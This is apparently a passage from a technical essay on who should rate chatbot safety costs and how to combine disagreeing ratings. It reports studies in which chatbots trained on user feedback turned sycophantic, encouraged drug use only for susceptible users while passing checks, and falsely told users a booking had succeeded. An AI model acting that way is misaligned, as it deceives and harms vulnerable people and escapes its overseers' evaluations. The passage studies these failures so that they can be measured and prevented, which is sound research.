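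Some of the standard is easy to dispute. The written guide tells crowdworkers that a chatbot must refuse to give out private details even about the user's relatives, because it can't know who they are. It also treats a flat refusal as safe, although an answer with advice and guidance should rank higher. So the app that ends the conversation when a user writes that he wants to die would probably be labeled safe, though it might rank low. None of the 14 categories mentions flattery or dependence, so the praise for the lonely user would probably be labeled safe too. A crowdworker who followed the guide would label the honest bad news and the grief conversation correctly but miss both violations. Ji and colleagues designed the guide for hostile questions, and it suits those much better.

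Raters sometimes need the user's history to judge a response, and a better guide would not supply it. Suppose a user asks the app to help her word an advertisement for a new home for her dog. A crowdworker who sees only this exchange will approve of a cheerful, competent answer. But if the user wrote last week that she wanted to die, she may be putting her affairs in order, and the cheerful answer is a serious failure. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the same difficulty for the chatbot, since the warning signs may be in a different conversation from the request. OpenAI has a model write short factual notes about earlier conversations, for use in rare high-risk situations. Raters could receive similar notes. In OpenAI's own tests, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some errors would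 end up in the labels. The notes also cover only self-harm and harm to others.

Alternatively, crowdworkers could read each user's whole history. The average BeaverTails exchange is about 75 words long, which takes 18 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, so a history of 200 such exchanges takes an hour. At USD 8 an hour, the reading alone costs 4 cents for a label on one exchange and USD 8 for a single label on the history. Reading whole histories would also show strangers everything that a vulnerable person has told the app. Dai and colleagues list the restriction to single exchanges as one of their method's limits.

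### Users

Users know their own history, what they agreed to, and when a message hurts them. They are the obvious people to ask if the cost function measures immediate distress or breaches of consent. But developers usually collect their approval instead, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These ratings give the wrong label for flattery, because a lonely user enjoys the praise.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Because the changes were made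 together, it is not known how much the thumbs data contributed.

The decision to launch is clearer evidence about users as raters. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's launch checks tested specifically for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the users and the testers, and it chose the users. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. In an earlier post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

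Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the problem in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, the user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs again. Some users, whom the researchers call "gameable", approve when the chatbot encourages them to give in. When all users were gameable, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, theft and violence, even though it started from a safety-trained model.

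Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the users gameable. The chatbot learned to recognise them from cues in the text, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. If a thumbs-down were the cost, the users who were harmed would record no cost. A developer who looked at average ratings would find nothing wrong, and the chatbot scored about the same as before training on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

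User approval can be misleading even when the user isn't vulnerable. In another setting, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error, which the user can't see. Users tended to react badly when told of an error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Any user could be fooled, because the chatbot's false message is their only information about the booking.

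No real people took part in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their settings, in which harmful choices turn out to be pleasant, is unrealistic. But the result about the 2 per cent requires only that a few real users approve of replies that harm them, which seems hard to deny after April 2025.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked, for what it calls disempowerment. A conversation disempowers a user if it moves them towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that go against their values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. For example, some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, with emojis and instructions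 on when to send them, and apparently sent what they got.

Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A rating collected at the time of drafting would have come before the regret, and many people who regret a message never return to the chatbot to report it.

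The finding is weaker than it may sound. Conversations with the potential for harm don't always cause it, so users may have been right to approve of some of them. The people who click a rating button are also not a random sample of users. Sharma and colleagues consider the possibility that many people simply want to defer to a chatbot, in which case their approval reflects a settled preference. Still, the data show that a thumbs-up is not a reliable sign that a conversation had no potential for harm.

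An obvious improvement is to ask users later. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The support app could ask its users after a month whether they wish they had never received a particular message. But harmed users may be less likely to reply. Suppose a message harmed 10 users out of 100, and that half of the unharmed users answer but only a fifth of the harmed ones do, because the others have deleted the app or are too ill. The designer gets 47 answers, of which 2 report harm. The measured rate of 4.3 per cent would satisfy a limit of 5 per cent, even though the true rate is 10 per cent.

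### Clinicians

A clinician can recognise violations that neither a crowdworker nor the user would notice. For example, a user may tell a chatbot that passing aircraft are putting thoughts into his head. A reply that agrees with him may look kind to an untrained reader, and the user may be grateful for it. A psychiatrist will recognise that the belief is a possible symptom of psychosis and that the reply strengthens the delusion.

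It is hard to get enough of the experts' time, especially since the relevant cases are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A psychiatrist reading messages at random would need to read about 10,000 to find one, which would take 28 hours at ten seconds each, so someone has to select the cases first. OpenAI asked its experts about challenging conversations. This was a sensible use of their time, but the results are weak evidence about the average conversation, which is what the limit applies to.

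More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to OpenAI's work. Psychiatrists and psychologists among them rated more than 1,800 replies from a new version of GPT-5 and earlier models as desirable or undesirable. They found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the new version than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic. Two experts gave a reply the same rating in 71 to 77 per cent of cases, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability.

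This is lower than the 82 per cent for the crowdworkers' safety labels, but it doesn't show that clinicians are worse raters, because the clinicians judged hard cases in their own field, where good practitioners can differ. The crowdworkers judged answers to openly provocative questions after two months of training on one guide.

It is possible to estimate how accurate the clinicians were, if one is willing to assume a lot. Suppose that each reply has a correct verdict, that every clinician finds it with the same probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate A is

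$$A = p^2+(1-p)^2,\qquad p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If clinicians make errors independently, agreement of 71 to 77 per cent implies that a single clinician is right 82 to 87 per cent of the time. If they share an error, for example because their training makes them all too tolerant of a certain tone, each would be right less often at the same rate of agreement. If some replies have no correct verdict, this measure of accuracy has no meaning for them.

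These figures come from OpenAI, whose chatbot the clinicians were rating. OpenAI drew the raters from its network of physicians and psychologists, whose members also wrote model answers and advised on how the chatbot should respond. Some raters may therefore have been judging replies against a standard they had helped to write. The ratings could still be right, but psychiatrists with no connection to OpenAI would provide a better test.

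A clinician who reads a transcript also lacks the feedback available in practice, where a therapist who says something clumsy can watch the patient's face, ask about it next week and change course. The transcript may end with the reply the clinician has to judge, so the label records whether the reply was good practice. That is useful for catching the refusal in a crisis, but a reply can follow good practice and still make a particular person worse.

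### AI models applying written rules

An AI model can read far more than any clinician. Sharma and colleagues used models to analyse 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, partly so that no person had to see users' conversations without permission. Their rules for Claude Opus 4.5, which did the rating, define four levels from none to severe for each type of disempowerment and for related conditions such as dependence. Confirming a delusion, for instance, counts as severe distortion of reality. Written rules are also open for anyone to read and dispute, which is what Jacobs and Wallach asked of people who measure contested constructs.

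Sharma and colleagues found that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". For a cost function, it matters more how often the model confuses "mild" with "moderate", since the finding about approval counts only conversations rated moderate or severe.

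The rules also determine which kinds of dependence the model can detect. Their example of severe dependence is a user who writes "I can't get through my day without you". Such a user is easier to flag than a lonely one who stops calling his friends but never writes anything like that.

OpenAI has automated graders too, including one for emotional reliance. The written guide behind this grader, which OpenAI calls a taxonomy, separates healthy use from exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. The grader scores whether the chatbot's replies follow the guide. Clinicians and graders both rated the new version of GPT-5 on challenging conversations:

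| Type of conversation | Clinicians: drop in undesirable replies, compared with GPT-4o | Graders: replies that fell short, previous GPT-5 and new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (677 replies) | 73% and 8% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (630 replies) | 23% and 9% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 replies) | 50% and 3% |

Failures on emotional reliance fell by 94 per cent according to the graders and by 42 per cent according to the clinicians. The two figures have different baselines, so the gap doesn't prove that the graders are too generous. Checking that would require comparing the graders' and clinicians' verdicts on the same replies, and OpenAI's post doesn't include that comparison.

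The 3 per cent is also not a rate of emotional reliance, because the grader scores only the chatbot's reply. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says that he prefers talking to AI over talking to real people, and the chatbot answers that it wants to add to what people give him, not replace them. This reply follows the guide, and whether the user then calls a friend doesn't affect its score. A cost function built from this grader would limit how often the chatbot gives dependent users badly worded replies, which may or may not reduce their dependence.

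OpenAI used the same taxonomies to train the chatbot and to track its progress. This is efficient, but any harm missing from the taxonomies is also missing from both the training and the evaluation. The same can happen without a written taxonomy when the judge and the policy learned from similar data.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of harmful reply and a judge recognises 900 of them, so it detects 90 per cent of harmful replies on a balanced test set. A policy with the same training also recognises those 900 kinds and avoids them. Any harmful replies it still sends come from the other 100 kinds, and the judge detects none of them. A judge with the same score but unrelated gaps would detect about 90 of those 100 kinds. A high score on a general test therefore does not guarantee that the judge can detect the violations this policy commits.

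Real judges and policies won't overlap so perfectly, and the evidence that they share blind spots about emotional harm is indirect. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which is trained on human preferences and supplies the reward when developers train a chatbot. Although it had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with the greater potential for disempowerment. Anyone who used such a model both to train a policy and to judge it would be relying on it to detect faults it had rewarded.

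The same study also has evidence on the other side. About 60 per cent of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same company as the judge, and the judge still rated 0.076 per cent of all conversations, or roughly 1,100, as severe distortions of reality. A judge with related training can evidently still detect some violations. One likely reason is that it answers a narrow question, such as whether the chatbot confirmed a delusion, after the conversation is over. It loses this advantage for harms that nobody has thought to ask about.

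Even a judge with unrelated training tends to be less reliable on the cases where it is most needed. In Ji and colleagues' study of answers from four chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with crowdworkers more often about the safer chatbots than about the two Alpaca models, which gave many harmful answers. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from their training data. It recognised open encouragement of drug use and extreme political flattery, but often missed subtler manipulation. After it removed conversations in which the chatbot falsely claimed to have made a booking, the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

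Emotional violations are often subtle, with nothing false or forbidden in any single reply. Longer transcripts could reveal harm that builds up over many turns, and OpenAI has announced evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. But the users in these tests are simulated too, so they become more dependent only if the simulator makes them.

### Cheap raters first, expensive ones later

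In practice, a designer would combine raters. An AI model could read every conversation and pass the suspicious ones to clinicians. Sharma and colleagues did something similar with two models, using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose which conversations Claude Opus 4.5 should examine. The smaller model kept almost 90 per cent of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential, or a related condition at those levels, so just over 10 per cent of them never reached the larger model.

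Clinicians save a lot of time if they review only the conversations that an AI model has flagged. Suppose a million conversations contain 1,000 violations, and the model flags 900 of these along with 9,000 harmless conversations. At five minutes each, clinicians would need 825 hours to review the flagged conversations, compared with more than 83,000 hours to review all of them.

The 100 missed violations are among the 990,100 conversations that no clinician reads. They are more likely to be of one kind, such as flattery, where the AI model's rules or training fall short, than to be a random tenth of all violations, which the designer could correct for in the count. If so, the clinicians' labels will include hardly any examples of flattery, and a cost model trained on them will learn that flattery is harmless. Clinicians could look for missed violations by reading a random sample of the unread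 conversations, but a sample of 1,000 would contain only 0.1 violations on average.

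## What disagreement among raters means and how it is combined

A CMDP requires one cost for each action, but raters usually give different answers. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 raters, all in the United States, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Of the 25 White raters, 36 per cent called it unsafe, compared with 70 per cent of the 23 Black raters. A majority vote gives this conversation a cost of 1. The average is 0.59 if "unsure" counts as 0, and the average for the Black raters alone is 0.70. To choose between these numbers, a designer needs to know why the raters disagreed.

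### Why raters disagree

Sometimes a rater slips, for example by clicking the wrong button or skipping half the text. Sometimes the instructions are unclear, and raters end up answering different questions. Raters can also understand a question in the same way and still disagree, because they have different values or because the harm would affect only some of them. More raters reduce the effect of slips, and better instructions reduce misunderstandings, but neither removes a real difference. A designer can look for the cause by asking the same raters again, rewording the question and comparing groups of raters:

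| Cause | If the same rater answers again | If the instructions improve | Pattern among raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | The answer often changes | Little changes | Scattered, or concentrated in a few careless people |
| Unclear instructions | The answer may or may not change | Agreement rises | Follows how people read the question |
| Different values or exposure to harm | The answer usually stays the same | The disagreement remains | Follows people's views or circumstances |

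The BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed more often after the researchers split one task into two stages, so some of their earlier disagreement probably came from the instructions. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect of wording in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*. Raters scored how harmful an AI-generated image was to themselves and how harmful others would find it. On a scale from 0 to 4, women's average was 0.23 points higher than men's for the first question but only 0.09 points higher for the second. A form that asks only how harmful an image is leaves each rater to choose between these questions, which will cause some disagreement.

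Groups of raters can disagree because of differences in knowledge as well as values. Raters who never learned about lynching at school may not know what a lynching tree is, and may call the conversation safe every time. Explaining the phrase and asking them again would show whether they lacked the knowledge or disagreed about the harm. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence made the Black raters more sensitive to the phrase. This is plausible, but the ratings alone can't confirm it.

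### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It can be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two raters judge 100 of the support app's messages. They both flag 1 message, each flags 4 that the other doesn't, and neither flags the remaining 91. They agree on 92 percent of the messages, but on only one of the nine that either of them flagged.

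Two people who each flagged 5 per cent of messages at random would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, or 90.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.92-0.905}{1-0.905}\approx 0.16$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the raters had each flagged half the messages, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent, and the same 92 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. Agreement rates such as the clinicians' 71 to 77 per cent are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each rater flagged a reply.

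Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. In the example, $D_o$ is 0.08 and $D_e$ is about 0.095, so alpha is also about 0.16. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some skipped items. It can also give more weight to larger disagreements. If researchers square the differences on a scale from 0 to 4, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

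Careless raters can produce the same low kappa or alpha as careful raters who are split between two opposing moral views. To tell these cases apart, researchers need many ratings of each item and some information about the raters.

### Ratings of chatbot conversations

Most annotation tasks use three to five raters per conversation. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used at least 60 in *DICES Dataset* so that they could study the disagreement among raters. The conversations came from people who had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply within five turns.

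| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173, in the United States and India | 123, in the United States |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123, or 104 after quality checks |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Main comparison | Countries | Age and racial or ethnic groups |

The researchers counted a conversation as unsafe for a rater if that rater answered yes to any of the safety questions. The questions cover harm, bias and misinformation, but also political affiliation and brand promotion, so "unsafe" is much broader than an emotional or ethical violation. Because a single yes is enough, mistakes also add up across questions. A rater with a 2 per cent chance of accidentally answering yes to each of 16 questions will call about 28 per cent of harmless conversations unsafe.

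Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters from DICES-350 for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. When Homan and colleagues screened the combined data, they also looked for raters who disagreed with others unusually often. This test alone could remove a careful rater with unusual values, so they examined the flagged raters' answers by hand before excluding anyone. In DICES-350 the checks removed 6 of 29 Black raters and 5 of 30 White raters, so there is no sign that they disproportionately removed Black raters. Aroyo and colleagues still say more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

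Trust and safety experts also labelled DICES-350, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34 per cent of conversations. In 30 per cent of all conversations, the experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, while the reverse happened in 4 per cent. A cost based on the crowd's majority label would have been 0 for about 105 conversations that the experts considered unsafe.

The lynching conversation is weaker evidence of a group difference than it looks. If Black and White raters had the same views, a gap at least as wide as the one between 36 and 70 per cent would still appear by chance in about 2 per cent of conversations, or seven out of 350. Homan and colleagues presumably chose this conversation because the gap was wide. To find out whether such differences were systematic, they analysed 252 raters' judgements of all 1,340 conversations with a Bayesian multilevel model.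 In simplified form, the model is

$$z_{ij}=u_i+w_j+\beta\cdot x_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the tendency of rater i to call conversation j unsafe, and two cut-off points divide it into "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe". The term $u_i$ is the rater's general strictness, $w_j$ is how unsafe the conversation generally appears, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. The term $x_i$ contains the rater's characteristics, including combinations such as ethnicity with gender, and β measures their effects. "Multilevel" means the model groups ratings by rater and by conversation, so hundreds of ratings from one strict person don't count as independent evidence. "Bayesian" means it combines prior assumptions with the data and gives each effect a range of probable values.

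Race or ethnicity alone had no clear effect for most groups, but it mattered in combination with gender. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5 per cent less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to give an answer other than "safe". Because these effects are opposite, the single "Asian" category in DICES-350 could hide both.

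Ratings also depended on the severity of the conversation. Indigenous raters' estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20 per cent for benign conversations to 53 per cent for extreme ones. For White raters, the difference was only 11 percentage points. But only 10 raters were Indigenous, and some estimates for them are very imprecise. Indigenous raters without education beyond high school were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.79 to 15.71. The paper also contradicts itself about age, reporting in one place that older people gave fewer "safe" ratings and in another that younger people gave more "unsafe" ratings.

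### Ratings of images

The 637 people who judged AI-generated images for Wang and colleagues belonged to 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) use the same ratings in *Whose View of Safety?* to study differences between these groups. Agreement was low (0.24 on a reliability measure that, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement), partly because the researchers favoured images on which trained raters had already disagreed.

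One study tested whether groups explain the disagreement by dividing the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.04 for women and 1.12 for Black raters, and it reached nearly 1.4 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. So some groups share a view, but most of the disagreement is within groups. A designer who treats a group's average as "the Black view" or "the women's view" overrides the views of many of its members.

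Rastogi and colleagues also simulated ordinary safety evaluations, in which only a few people rate each image. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set of scores. Black, Latinx and South Asian raters each tended to flag for bias 24 to 28 images that other raters passed. That is 5 to 6 per cent of the 450 images in this category, a small share but comparable to a cost limit of 5 per cent.

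In this study the experts were often more lenient than the crowd, the opposite of what happened in DICES. According to the 2024 report on the same images, most experts considered about a quarter of them safe, but the diverse raters considered those images unsafe. Many of these images involved stereotypes. Neither study collected demographic information about its experts that could help explain the difference.

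### One conversation, several costs

The lynching conversation can have very different costs depending on how the designer combines the ratings:

| Method | Cost | Main assumption | Whose answers may count for little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | There is one right answer, and most raters find it | Any minority, however strongly it objects |
| Mean | 0.59 | Every rater's answer deserves equal weight | Small groups |
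| Most affected group, here Black raters | 0.70 | The designer knows who bears the harm | Everyone else |
| Dawid and Skene's model | Nearly 1 | There is one right answer, and raters differ only in accuracy | Minorities with a consistent standard of their own |
| Prediction of each rater | None until someone combines the predictions | Past ratings predict a person's future judgements | People unlike the raters |
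| Jury learning | 0.45 with 9 White and 3 Black jurors, 0.53 with 6 of each | The designer can justify the allocation of seats | Groups without seats |
| Distributional preference learning | 0.59 if the designer takes the mean, 1 at the 90th percentile | The spread of scores reflects real differences | People outside the part of the distribution that the designer uses |

With a limit of 0.05, a policy whose other replies have zero cost could give replies like this one in 5 per cent of conversations under majority vote, 7.1 per cent under the Black raters' cost and 8.5 per cent under the mean. Majority vote is the strictest of the three here because it rounds 59 per cent up to 1. But it would round 40 per cent down to 0, so the limit would not restrict how often the policy could send a message that upsets two users in five.

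The majority also depends on who is in the pool. If 80 White and 20 Black raters had answered at the same rates as those groups did in DICES, only 43 of the 100 would have called the conversation unsafe, and the cost would be 0. With five raters, the result also depends on chance. Five people drawn from a large pool like the original one would give an unsafe majority 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if all five were White and 84 per cent if all five were Black.

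The mean avoids these jumps, though it still depends on the pool of raters and on how the designer counts those who are unsure. The lynching conversation has a cost of 0.63 if unsure answers count as half unsafe, and 0.64 if they are left out. A mean of yes-or-no answers reflects how many people object but not how badly they are affected. If a message severely distresses 4 per cent of users and leaves the others indifferent, its cost is 0.04, which is low enough that the app could send it at every opportunity.

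Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested several rules in training. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender, with about three raters per reply. They then fine-tuned seven language models on toxicity ratings that they had combined in five ways:

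| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | 0.242 |
| Mean | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's answer | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but some of the result has a simpler explanation. Raters differed in about 85 per cent of cases, so keeping only unanimous ratings discards most of the data. The mean of three ratings also has less random error than a single rating, so it would be better training data even if all the raters had the same values. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity, so the results don't show whether any group of people found the replies less toxic. The training used preferences and did not impose a cost limit. Still, the choice of rule for combining ratings had a large effect. The 0.084 difference between using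 all ratings and using the majority was more than twice the effect of training on women's ratings instead of men's.

If the raters' errors are the main problem, a model of rater quality can help. A standard one goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979). It assumes that each item has a true label that nobody observes, and that each rater has a fixed sensitivity, the share of true violations they flag, and a fixed specificity, the share of harmless items they don't flag. The calculation has four steps:

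1. Guess each item's label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each rater's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Recalculate the probability that each item is a violation, giving more weight to raters who appear more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose that everyone who judged the lynching conversation has a sensitivity and specificity of only 60 per cent, and that violations are as common as harmless conversations. Leaving out the unsure raters, the odds that the conversation is a violation are

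$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{61-35}=1.5^{26}\approx 38{,}000\text{ to }1$$

The model turns a split of 61 to 35 into near certainty because it treats the answers as independent measurements of one fact. This is reasonable for a factual question, such as whether a message mentions a dose, but not when raters differ in their values. Suppose 80 raters share one standard, and 20 others share a stricter one that counts an extra 100 of 1,000 messages as violations. The model will treat the 20 raters' extra flags as false alarms and give those 100 messages a cost near 0. More ratings from the same people would only push that cost closer to 0.

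Other methods delay combining the raters' answers. Aroyo and colleagues report that Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran improved hate speech detection by training a network to predict each rater's answer individually, with most of the network shared between raters. Such a network needs many ratings from each person. Ali and colleagues' participants rated only five replies each, which is too few to learn someone's standard. Asking a language model to imitate a group is cheaper but unreliable. Rastogi and colleagues told a small model to rate images as a member of a given demographic group, and its scores had an average correlation of 0.23 with the group's real ratings, compared with 0.02 without the demographic information.

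After predicting 104 answers to a new message, the designer still has to combine them into one cost. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the designer allocates seats on a jury to raters with particular characteristics. The system repeatedly draws raters to fill the seats, averages each jury's predicted answers and takes the median of these averages. For the lynching conversation, a jury of 9 White and 3 Black raters would give about 0.45, while one with 6 of each would give 0.53. If the designer turns the result into a yes or no at 0.5, giving three White raters' seats to Black raters changes the cost from 0 to 1. Jury learning makes the choice of jury visible, as Jacobs and Wallach recommend for contested constructs, but it doesn't determine which jury is right.

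*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) addresses a problem that arises when raters compare messages instead of scoring them. Their answers can depend on "hidden context", the paper's term for influences that are missing from the data, such as a rater's background. Suppose 80 of 100 raters would put the harm of message A at 0.1 and of message B at 0.2, while the other 20 would put A at 1 and B at 0.1. A is more harmful on average, at 0.28 compared with 0.18, but 80 per cent of raters would judge B worse, so a model trained on their comparisons would give B the higher cost. In the paper's own example, ordinary preference learning gives too little weight to a minority of low-income students who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, a form of US financial aid.

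The proposed remedy is to predict a range of possible scores for each message. A wide range suggests that people may disagree, and a cautious designer can use a high percentile as the cost. At the 90th percentile, A would have a cost of 1 and B a cost of 0.2. But rating mistakes also widen the range, so careless raters could make a harmless message look dangerous.

### Separate limits for separate groups

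A designer can also leave the groups' costs separate and give each its own limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C^{g}(\pi)\le d\quad\text{for every group }g$$

$J_C^{g}$ is the expected cost according to raters from group g. Training uses a separate multiplier λ for each group. For a support app, it may be better to calculate each group's cost only from conversations with its members, but this requires knowing which users belong to each group.

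The main argument for separate limits is that an average can hide harm that falls entirely on one group. The support app, for example, met its 0.05 limit while prompting one of four groups at every vulnerable moment. A separate limit for that group would rule this out. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues more generally that aligning models with average preferences erases legitimate differences between groups. It adds that other ways of combining feedback could, in principle, preserve them.

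Giving each message the cost assigned by its strictest group is harsher than setting a separate limit for each group. Suppose the limit is 0.05, message A upsets 10 per cent of one group and nobody in another, and message B does the reverse. A policy that sends each message half the time has a cost of 0.05 for both groups, so it satisfies the separate limits. Under the strictest-group rule, every message costs 0.10, so the same policy is at twice the limit.

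The strictest-group rule can also lead a policy to avoid whole subjects. If each of 30 groups objected to a different 3 per cent of subjects, the rule would assign a cost to 90 per cent of all subjects. Real objections overlap, so the effect would be smaller, but a support app could still learn to say nothing about race, religion or sexuality. The people who most need to discuss racism would then lose that help, and many of them would belong to the group the rule was meant to protect.

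The group of raters that flags the most content isn't necessarily the one harmed most. Homan and colleagues describe a study by Kumar and colleagues in which LGBTQ+ people were more likely than others to call social media posts toxic, but people who often saw others targeted by toxic content were less likely to, and may have become used to it. Rastogi and colleagues (2024) warn that people affected by a harm should help identify it, however sensitive they appear in the ratings.

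Choosing the strictest group after seeing the ratings also exaggerates the cost. Suppose the 104 raters had come from five groups of about equal size, and every rater had the same 59 per cent chance of calling the lynching conversation unsafe. The highest group rate would average about 71 per cent by chance alone. The Black raters' rate of 70 per cent is therefore much better evidence if the designer chose them in advance, because of the history of lynching, than if she chose them because their rate was high.

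Few researchers have tried to train models on the full range of human values, according to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026). *Projection Optimization* (2025) comes close to setting limits for each group. It gives each group a target region for several kinds of reward, such as a minimum for each kind, and trains the model to reduce the weighted average of the squared distances from these regions. But the method uses rewards rather than safety costs, and it doesn't enforce the targets as limits, so one group can remain outside its target if bringing it closer would move others too far from theirs.

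*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains a safety cost by comparing the new policy's whole cost distribution with that of a reference policy. The constraint is meant to keep the new policy from exceeding any given level of cost more often than the reference policy does. This could prevent a low average from hiding a few terrible replies. But if the designer had already averaged the raters' scores for each reply, the constraint would not recover their disagreement. If 10 per cent of raters give a reply a cost of 1 and the rest give it 0, its mean cost is 0.1, and the constraint would treat it the same as a reply that every rater scored 0.1.

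Separate limits also require reliable estimates for each group, which are hard to get from a few raters. If one of ten raters is unusually strict and flags 30 per cent of messages, that person adds 0.03 to the group's average cost, more than half of a 0.05 limit. Having the same ten raters judge more messages would not help, because the strict rater would flag about 30 per cent of those too.

Statisticians often stabilise such estimates by moving them towards the overall average. One simple formula for a group of n raters is

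$$\hat{c}_g=\frac{n\,\bar{c}_g+k\,\bar{c}}{n+k}$$

Here $\bar{c}_g$ is the group's own average, $\bar{c}$ is the average of all raters, and k controls the strength of the adjustment. With k = 20 and an overall average of 0.59, a group of 10 raters with an average of 0.70 gets an estimate of 0.63, while a group of 230 with the same average gets 0.69. The adjustment reduces the influence of one eccentric rater, but it also moves small groups' estimates towards the majority view, which separate limits were supposed to protect them from. The better solution is to recruit more people from the groups most likely to be harmed. When money is short, Homan and colleagues recommend having each person rate fewer conversations so that more people can rate each one.

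## Turning judgements into a cost score

During training, a policy produces many replies that no rater has seen, so a cost model assigns each one a cost. To build this model, engineers usually take a language model, replace the part that picks the next word with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the network until its numbers fit the raters' judgements. These judgements can be rankings of replies or labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", and the meaning of the number depends on which kind the engineers used.

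### Scores from rankings

The standard way to turn rankings into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each item has a score, and that the chance of one item ranking above another depends only on the difference between their scores. Let C(y, x) be the cost of reply y to message x. If a rater compares two replies to the same message, the chance that she calls the first more harmful is

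$$P(y_1\text{ worse than }y_2)=\frac{e^{C(y_1,x)}}{e^{C(y_1,x)}+e^{C(y_2,x)}}=\sigma\bigl(C(y_1,x)-C(y_2,x)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when they differ by 1, and 95 per cent when they differ by 3.

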